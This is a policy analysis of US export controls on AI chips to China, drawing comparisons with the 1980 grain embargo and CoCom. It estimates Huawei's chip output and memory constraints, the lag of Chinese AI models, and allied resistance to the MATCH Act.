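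Even so, SMIC can make enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it called a conservative estimate. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which need 3 million working dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 50 of them would work at a 35 percent yield. Huawei therefore needs about 60,000 wafers for the whole year, or one month of SMIC's capacity. Phone chips and other customers take much of the rest, but SMIC's capacity clearly does not limit the number of AI chips.

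### Feeding it with memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. HBM is a stack of thin memory chips with thousands of tiny connections. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024.

Chinese firms anticipated the ban and bought about 13 million memory stacks before it took effect. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight. Huawei also got about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company, so many chips counted as Chinese-made contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. China used its stocks to delay the loss of supply, as the Soviet Union did in 1980. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026.

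Its estimate of how Huawei will reach 1.5 million chips this year shows how much depends on that stockpile:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Huawei designed the 950 around this shortage. To answer a user's question, chips first process the question, which requires a lot of calculation, and then generate the answer, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. Huawei uses the 950PR, which has slower memory, for the first step and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second.

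Chinese HBM production has barely started. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expected that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

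Prices also point to memory as the tightest stage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), which relays Reuters, reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT at the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, and more than six times as many at $37,000.

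### Why equipment controls may matter more

A ban on a chipmaking machine denies China every chip the machine would have made over its working life, while a ban on a finished chip denies it only that chip. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, because the largest fill a room and need the manufacturer's engineers to install and service them.

Equipment will also limit China's computing power once memory is plentiful. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 it should have 11 times as much HBM but get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times. Chinese memory makers can narrow the first factor by building factories. The second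 depends largely on how densely SMIC can print transistors, which depends on its lithography machines.

For the next year or two, finished chips matter more to China's computing power than chipmaking machines do. Importing one million H200s would immediately add 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. An official trying to limit China's computing power in 2027 would therefore focus on chip sales, smuggling and renting, while one planning for 2032 would focus on the machines. Many of those machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies, so the longer-term policy needs more help from other governments.

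The equipment controls also leave out most of the machines that align and bond stacked layers of circuits. Huawei plans to get around its printing limit by stacking two such layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one kind of bonding machine, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But stacking lowers yield, because both layers have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, half of the stacked phone chips would work, compared with fewer than 2 percent of stacked 800 square millimetre AI chips. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to have stacked chips two years earlier.

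### Output up to 2030

Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is under 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the top of the range.

With the stockpile gone and only Chinese HBM to rely on, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed instead of calculation, its share would be about 3 percent. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supplied, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output in H100-equivalents would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

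In the most optimistic case, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and puts 30 percent of them into HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should make several times that many in 2028. The forecasts for China depend on how fast its memory makers learn a difficult process, and they could be badly wrong in either direction, but a twofold or threefold error would not change the comparison much.

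### Chips last

Soviet cattle ate the grain that arrived in 1980, so the country needed a new supply the next year. Chips work for years, so each year's shortfall in China's computing power adds to those of previous years.

The estimate for 2026 is rougher than the one for 2025. A fifth of Nvidia's output now looks too high for China's share, because Chinese companies have not matched the spending of American ones. At 15 percent, they would have bought about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $35 billion at the B300's price of around $40,000. For comparison, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

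Huawei's 880,000 and its rivals' chips add up to about 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 312,000, and smugglers bring in faster chips each year, so a rough allowance for 2026 is 450,000. Legal imports were close to zero. Washington licensed the H200, but conflicting American and Chinese rules held up shipments, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has published an estimate of how much rented computing power grew, so the 500,000 used here is an assumption. Total supply is then about 2.1 million, which leaves China another 1.4 million short. That brings the total missing at the end of 2026 to about 2.6 million, more than twice the figure a year before. If China's share would have been 10 percent, the extra shortfall in 2026 is only about 250,000, and at 20 percent it is about 2.5 million.

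The controls were slow to affect China's computing power because chips last, and China kept every chip it had bought before October 2022. But lifting the controls would not make up for the chips China had gone without, whereas lifting the grain embargo restored the missing supply within a season.

But old shortfalls matter less over time because the industry is growing so fast. Nvidia's output in 2026 exceeds everything the world's chip designers sold through 2025. A country that missed the years up to 2025 but could buy freely from 2026 would have most of its proper share within two years. So China's position depends mainly on what it has been able to get recently, and a sender that eases its controls for a year or two gives up much of what its earlier controls achieved.

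### The frontier moves

Unlike a buyer of wheat, which was as useful for feed in 1981 as in 1980, a country under chip controls has to keep up with a standard that keeps rising. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that chip speed in 16-bit calculations doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip four years behind is seven times slower, about the gap between Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. Epoch AI still expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia is improving faster than its long-run average, and expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

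How much the shortfall matters depends on what China wants the chips for. To compete with American companies for customers, Chinese developers need models about as good as the American ones, so improvements in American models hurt them. A weapons designer or a surveillance agency needs only a model that is good enough for the job. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, points out that Soviet technology trailed American technology for decades while the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival.

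### Efficiency gains shorten the lag

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as researchers find better methods. A country short of chips can therefore reach any fixed level of ability later with the chips it has. The leading country benefits from the same methods, so the gap in chips remains, but the delay it causes may be short.

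A simple formula gives its size. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power as the follower, developers everywhere get g times more out of each chip every year, and the computing power that goes into the largest models grows c times a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, where

T = ln k / (ln g + ln c)

China had about 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the rest of the world had about six times as much. Estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite imply that c is about 3. The delay is then about ten months if g is 3 and about four months if g is 60. Without controls, China would have had 4 million H100-equivalents and k would have been 4, which gives a delay of three to eight months. By this estimate, the controls had lengthened China's lag by only one or two months by the end of 2025.

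That result is fragile. It assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as quickly as American ones, and that national totals are a fair guide to how much computing power a single developer can use on a single model. The shortfall could also cause a longer delay from now on. If China had to rely on Huawei's output alone, k would be about 25 and the delay would be between seven months and a year and a half.

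The formula also covers only building models, not running them. Serving twice as many users, or running twice as many AI agents, takes about twice the computing, however recent the model is. A shortage of computing for running models causes slow service, high prices and fewer users long before it affects test scores. Efficiency gains also reduce the computing needed to run models, but they help the leader just as much.

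### What Chinese developers have managed

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to training with less computing power. Developers may prefer to blame Washington for a weak model, but buyers also behave as if chips are scarce. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Chinese-made chips still could not fully replace the H200.

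Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have ranged from a few weeks to most of a year. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI (2026)).

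Estimates of V4 Pro's ability depend on which tests are used. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some whose questions are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but it solved 44 percent of a private programming test, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5, and 32 percent of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71 percent. CAISI then scored all the models on one scale, which put GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task at more than ten times V4 Pro's. A private test is harder to prepare for, so CAISI's estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's.

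Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that China's lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models scored 6 percent below American ones in June, before K3 came out, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

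*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests that the British and American testing bodies ran on K3 a week after its release. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and tries to turn each one into a working attack. In The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

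| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers, out of 10 attempts | 1 | | 6 and 7 for the strongest two |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. The gap is still much too large for these caveats to explain.

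K3 was close to the top in general rankings but far behind in hacking. The title of an article by The Decoder suggests that distillation may be part of the reason. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which passes on common skills with little computing power but may not pass on rare ones. If distillation is part of the reason, some of the apparent catching up depends on access to American models and is weak evidence about Chinese computing power. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed a crackdown on distillation among the causes, along with export controls.

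### Slowed down or sped up

Epoch AI's study of Huawei argues that the export controls have slowed China. The controls on memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, and those on lithography limit how good each chip is. Rising prices, sold-out chips and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia are consistent with this.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues the opposite, that Huawei came back arguably stronger after American sanctions by relying on its own technology. It adds that the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it did obtain, which is not true of China. Huawei's output has grown. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, according to Epoch AI, then about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The controls gave Chinese developers a reason to put up with Huawei's awkward software, and their complaints help Huawei improve it. As with Brazil's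 soybeans, the full effect of such a response can take decades to appear.

Much of the evidence for the second view is inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of Chinese firms' market share, but a country that can import few chips will have a high domestic share however few it makes. Beijing had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so part of the growth would have happened without the export controls.

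The two views are compatible, because controls can enlarge China's chip industry and still leave China with less computing power if the extra home production is smaller than the lost imports. At the end of 2025, it fell short by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, even counting smuggling and renting. The stronger form of the second view, that the controls have backfired, holds only if home production overtakes the lost imports. If Nvidia makes nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and China would have bought 15 percent of them without the controls, Chinese firms would have to make about 15 million that year to make up for the lost imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million using only Chinese memory.

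The first real test comes in 2027, when Huawei must do without its stockpile of foreign memory. If its output falls or stalls, its growth up to 2026 owed a lot to stockpiles and smuggling. If CXMT produces memory well ahead of forecasts, the ban on HBM will have created a competitor within about three years.

Another way to test whether bans spur invention is to compare Chinese progress in the parts of chipmaking that the controls cover with progress in the parts they don't. If they do, Chinese firms should be advancing fastest in lithography, where they can buy the least foreign equipment. So far they have progressed more in assembling and bonding chips, where they can still buy foreign machines, but they were strong in assembly long before the controls.

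The most direct evidence would be which chips Chinese developers choose when they can buy freely. As long as Beijing discourages Nvidia purchases and Washington restricts them, orders for Huawei's Ascend chips are weak evidence of their quality. If both governments allowed unrestricted H200 sales and DeepSeek or Moonshot still trained its largest models on Ascend chips, that would be difficult to reconcile with the view that the controls only slowed China down.

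## Why allied suppliers break ranks

Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines China would need to catch up in chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. An American ban on these goods works only if those companies stop selling too. Their governments are friendly to Washington, but each country gains by selling what the others withhold, and may care less than Washington does about keeping these goods from China.

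Suppose a supplier makes a profit m on each unit it sells to the target, and values each unit the target goes without at v. Other sellers would replace a share r of whatever this supplier holds back. Let t be the penalty it would face for selling, or the reward for refusing. Joining the embargo pays only if

v × (1 − r) + t > m

Suppose each tonne sold to the target earns a profit of $30 and sellers face no penalties. The leading country values each tonne denied at $100, and an ally values it at $40. If nobody else is selling, both do better by withholding. If other sellers replace half of the withheld supply, the benefit falls to $50 a tonne for the leader, which keeps withholding, and to $20 for the ally, which resumes selling even though its opinion of the target has not changed. An embargo also raises the price the target will pay, which increases the profit for anyone still selling,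 as it did for Argentina's corn exporters in 1980.

### The exporters' promises of 1980

On 12 January 1980, eight days after President Carter cancelled the Soviet grain sales, American officials met the other large exporters: Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community. According to the CIA, none of them would cut its own sales, but they said they would not replace the cancelled grain, directly or indirectly. In return, the United States, which now needed other buyers for that grain, promised not to sell more in their traditional markets.

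Argentina soon made clear it would not cooperate. The others refused to name a ceiling in tonnes and would commit only to "traditional or historic levels", which turned out to mean at least as much as in any earlier year. Every major exporter except Canada shipped the Soviet Union a record quantity. All of them, including Argentina, agreed to exchange figures on sales and shipments, but the European Community withheld figures for grain passing through its northern ports, citing commercial secrecy. The CIA thought some American grain was leaking through those ports, among others. Nobody discussed soybeans, meal or meat at the January meeting, so no promise covered them.

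Even these loose promises may have had some effect. In January American analysts had estimated that Moscow could replace 6 to 9 million tonnes if the exporters cooperated and 12 to 15 million if they did not. It replaced 8.6 million, which suggests that the promises kept out at least 3 million tonnes, but the limits of Soviet ports may account for most of that difference.

The bargain broke down when Washington signed a grain agreement with China, a traditional customer of Canada and Australia. Both governments considered this a breach of Washington's January promise. By early 1981 the CIA expected Canada to ship the Soviet Union 6.5 million tonnes, one and a half times as much as the year before. Only Australia and the European Community still meant to hold their sales at the previous year's level, and both planned to review that after Ronald Reagan took office on 20 January.

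### CoCom

CoCom, the Western committee that controlled technology sales to the communist bloc, had more favorable conditions for keeping its members together. They were military allies against the main country they were embargoing, and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of their total trade. The United States and most of its NATO allies started CoCom in 1949, Japan joined in 1952, and Spain and Australia brought the membership to seventeen in the 1980s.

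Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the bloc, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. The members never signed a treaty, because some governments did not want to advertise that they discriminated against communist countries. A member that wanted to sell something on the list had to ask the others for an exception. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, a single objection could block one, and the United States objected most often. Each government policed its own exporters. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, note that only the United States controlled its goods after a first foreign buyer resold them.

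Allied support for embargoes rose and fell with how threatened the allies felt. During the Korean War the members agreed to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, and American law made aid to allies conditional on joining such embargoes (a large t in the formula above). Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* describes how that support declined after the 1953 armistice. The stricter rules for China ended in 1957, but the United States kept its own embargo until 1971. Japan's trade with China grew from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million by 1965.

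CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short and most items on it had an obvious military use. As the United States asked for more exceptions during the thaw of the 1970s, so did the other members, and requests reached thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

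### The pipeline and the propellers

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas, and their engineering firms had contracts to supply equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, then extended them to companies in Europe. Washington was in effect ordering European firms to break contracts that their governments supported, even though it had lifted its own grain embargo in April 1981 and American farmers could sell to Moscow.

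European governments told their firms to ignore the American ban on supplying the Soviet pipeline and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually Reagan's firmest ally, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against Western Europe. The embargo had little effect on the Soviet Union, and Reagan dropped the pipeline sanctions in November 1982.

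In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that some Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them much quieter and harder to track. Investigators traced the propellers to advanced milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, had supplied the equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry registered them as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers kept updating the software in Soviet plants until 1984.

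Toshiba at first turned the Soviet buyers down but reconsidered, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, when it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. With rivals already supplying the goods, refusing would lose Toshiba a sale and deny the Soviet navy very little. The French government later defended its firms' sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

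Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the Capitol steps. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years, and the whole Toshiba group from government contracts for the same period. The Jamestown Foundation cites an estimate that finding new ways to track the quieter Soviet submarines could have cost the Defense Department up to $8 billion. Galeev and Sastry point out that no other evasion of CoCom drew such a strong American response, and attribute this partly to worries about Japan as a commercial rival.

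### How much of a lead CoCom preserved

Most estimates of how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back come from American defence officials, and the estimates disagree. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about 2 to 5 years. In the 1980s the department used documents leaked by a KGB engineer to estimate that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut it to 4 to 6 years a decade later. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things.

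Neither estimate separates the effect of the controls from the effect of a planned economy that was slow to adopt any new technology. Philip Hanson, an economist who carefully studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. This evidence supports little more than a delay of a few years in some fields.

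*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, draws a pessimistic lesson from this record. Its argument has three steps, each making the next more likely.

Control lists grow because armies and civilian industries use the same technology, so officials can always find a military use for one more product. Presidents also add goods to punish the target for something else it has done, and legislators compete to look tough. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still trying to restrict personal computers sold in ordinary shops worldwide. The chip controls began as what Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called a "small yard" with a "high fence". In October 2023 the administration extended licensing requirements to another forty-three countries, and in December 2024 it added memory and twenty-four more types of chipmaking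 equipment.

A longer control list lets more goods through, because officials have more licences to judge and exporters see less reason to give up sales of goods that hardly matter to an army. By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand agents collecting foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

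When export controls cause American firms to lose business to allied ones, Washington applies its own rules to the allied firms and their governments object, as European governments did in 1982 over the Soviet gas pipeline. Lind and Mastanduno expect this conflict to be worse with China, because the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from it. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. No standing committee coordinates the controls, so each ally joins at its own pace. Chinese firms used the gap between the American announcement and the allied ones to stockpile lithography machines.

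Galeev and Sastry are more positive about CoCom, writing that it worked despite its leaks. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and credits export controls with a key role in winning the Cold War. It observes that Russia after 1989 looked to visitors like early-1950s America, but this is weak evidence for the controls because the planned economy could have produced the same result without them. Galeev and Sastry themselves cite Soviet archives in which a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee were all trying to get the same IBM computer.

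Both camps agree that the controls leaked, that the Soviet Union made poor use of what it got, and that China is a harder target, but they disagree about the remedy. The Jamestown Foundation wants a new CoCom with proper enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno think a formal body would force governments such as South Korea's to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and that some would stay out. If success means slowing a rival by a few years in a few important fields, CoCom probably succeeded, especially while its list of controlled goods was short.

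### Four allies and the reach of American law

| | Chokepoint | Conduct so far | Reasons to hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | ASML's lithography machines | Its own controls on ASML's advanced machines since 2023, tightened several times | China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue |
| **Japan** | Chipmaking machines from Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon; chemicals | Controls that avoid naming China; resisted adding chemicals | Chinese retaliation, especially over minerals |
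| **South Korea** | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | No control law of its own as of 2025; its firms follow American rules | Large sales and factories in China |
| **Taiwan** | TSMC's advanced chip factories | TSMC supplied Huawei through a shell company despite the American rules | Chinese retaliation; fear of a war |

American officials negotiate with each of these governments separately but don't strictly need their agreement. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department's authority reaches almost every advanced chip, because almost every chip factory uses some American machine or design software. The department has since extended this reasoning to chipmaking machines. It now claims jurisdiction over the most advanced lithography machines, however small their American content. Under the rules of December 2024, a single American chip in a major component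 of the plant that made a tool can be enough to bring that tool under the department's jurisdiction.

CoCom needed every member's consent, whereas the chip controls rely on the penalty for disobeying. A company that defies the Commerce Department risks losing American parts, software and customers, so the penalty is large even where the home government sees little value in the embargo. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background". Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production in 2026, and if South Korea still has no export control law, that limit depends largely on two Korean companies obeying American rules.

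American law also has gaps in its reach. In June 2026 two senators asked the administration to stop contract manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, covered the request a week after the administration moved to stop sales of finished Nvidia chips to such subsidiaries.

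The drawbacks of this method appear slowly. Foreign firms that want to avoid American jurisdiction can redesign their products without American parts or technology. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of satellites, where strict controls encouraged foreign makers to do this and the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. ASML could not replace its American parts quickly, but every new rule gives ASML and its potential European suppliers a reason to start. Japan reasoned the same way about soybeans after 1973. Pressing allies on chips also uses up goodwill that Washington then lacks for other requests, and allied governments had a further grievance in 2026 after losing access to two American AI models for some weeks.

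### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would set a timetable for this threat. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April with two colleagues. The bill responds mainly to allied firms selling what American firms may not. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) quotes supporters who accuse foreign suppliers of free riding. One supporter, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one. It is also the third-largest American one, so American firms still have a good deal of this trade.

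As introduced, the bill sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and the Chinese factories to be covered. The factories include those of SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT.
2. Diplomats start asking allies at once to ban sales of the listed machines anywhere in China, and to stop supplying and servicing the listed factories. After 90 days they brief Congress, including on what the United States could offer in return.
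3. Within 150 days, the two departments certify for each ally either that it has matched the American controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking verifiable steps.
4. Where diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department takes jurisdiction over that country's equipment and applies the ban itself, directly or by restricting essential parts.

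The department could lift its controls if an ally later adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if the ally weakened its own. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt from the countrywide ban, an exemption that protects Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The text describes a negotiated agreement as the best route to alignment, but allies would negotiate under a deadline, knowing that the department would impose its own controls if they refused.

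The deadline also gives Chinese buyers advance notice. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the 150 days would end in mid-May 2027, and an extension could run to August. Chinese firms stockpiled memory before the December 2024 ban, and they would have at least as much reason to order machines before the deadline. The drafters evidently anticipated this, since an extension requires a report on steps taken to prevent stockpiling.

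Dutch opposition became much more vocal in November. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that, if it passed, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, calls this a sharp turn for a government that criticised American restrictions in 2023 and then introduced its own controls the same year. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma asked for European support and that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in the dispute, but its account agrees with the others.

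In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Beside him in Paris, President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure, according to Chen (2026) in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

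The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it, along with two others that restrict and track AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that negotiators had already softened the terms on servicing. ASML would need an American licence to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban. But by 8 December *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) was reporting that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and would probably slip to the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue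 against it.

The Dutch have a fair complaint that Washington is inconsistent. In January 2026 it opened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, in return for a share of the proceeds, while pressing ASML to give up more of its own trade. Canada and Australia made much the same objection in 1980. One of the companion bills would bar sales to China of chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. That would make the American request easier to defend, but the H200 would still be subject to case-by-case licensing.

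### Whether few suppliers make defection easier to prevent

Having few suppliers does help a coalition. Defection is easier to see, because a lithography machine comes from a known factory and is hard to move unnoticed. A sole supplier also cannot argue that someone else will make the sale if it refuses. When ASML withholds its extreme ultraviolet machines, China cannot buy them elsewhere, so r is close to zero. In 1980, by contrast, Canada could reasonably think that Argentina would ship whatever grain Canada withheld.

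Chip controls can also survive defections that would break a grain embargo. Grain exporters are substitutes for one another, so one defector can do a lot of damage. If each exporter has an independent 20 percent chance of defecting, a group of five holds firm only 33 percent of the time, and a group of two holds firm 64 percent of the time. But a chipmaker needs lithography, memory and a factory, and a ban that holds at any one of these stages limits its output. If each of the three stages has two suppliers with the same 20 percent chance of defecting, the chance that the ban fails at all three is 0.36 cubed, or about 5 percent. The real risk is higher because the defections would not be independent. Beijing could threaten every ally's mineral supplies at once, and one ally's defection encourages the others, as French sales encouraged Toshiba.

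Suppliers at the same stage of the chip supply chain still have a reason to break ranks, because each can win sales that the others give up. SK Hynix, Samsung and America's Micron sell competing memory. Tokyo Electron competes with American toolmakers, which is why the American firms resent the present rules. With two or three sellers, a single defector with enough capacity can replace most of what the others withhold, so coordination has to be nearly complete.

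Concentration also makes it harder for allies to comply. Giving up China would cost ASML about a fifth of its revenue, and a loss at such a large company matters more in a small country. The same concentration gives the ally some leverage. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips on ASML's machines, so if Washington punished ASML by cutting off its American parts, it would soon damage its own supply of AI chips. This limits how far Washington can carry out its threats against ASML over its Chinese sales.

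## What embargoes cost producers at home

An embargo takes a customer away from the sender's own producers. Their loss depends on whether other buyers take what the target would have bought. During the 1980 grain embargo against the Soviet Union, American farmers found other buyers at somewhat lower prices. Because AI chips are scarce worldwide, Nvidia can currently find other buyers for almost every chip it is barred from selling to China.

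### Grain prices in 1980

President Carter announced the grain embargo on a Friday, and regulators closed the grain futures markets for the following Monday and Tuesday. Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, tracked cash prices over the next nine months. Corn in Chicago fell from $2.63 a bushel on the day before the announcement to $2.30 a week later, a drop of about 12 percent. By 5 February it had risen to $2.68. Wheat in Kansas City fell from $4.40 to $4.01, recovered, then fell to $3.78 in April and did not return to $4.40 until September.

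Cochrane blamed most of the spring slump on news of good crop weather. Bad weather then pushed corn above $3.40 in August.

Despite the recovery, farmers still lost something, mainly a price rise that never came. Corn exports in the first eight months of 1980 were nearly 6 percent higher than a year earlier, and wheat exports were 8 percent higher. According to Cochrane, traders and farmers believed, but rarely said, that selling another 12 million tonnes of corn to the Soviet Union would have made prices soar as they had in 1973. He thought they were partly right. But the extra demand would have been only about 6 million tonnes, because Moscow got the other half from sellers whose usual customers then turned to the United States.

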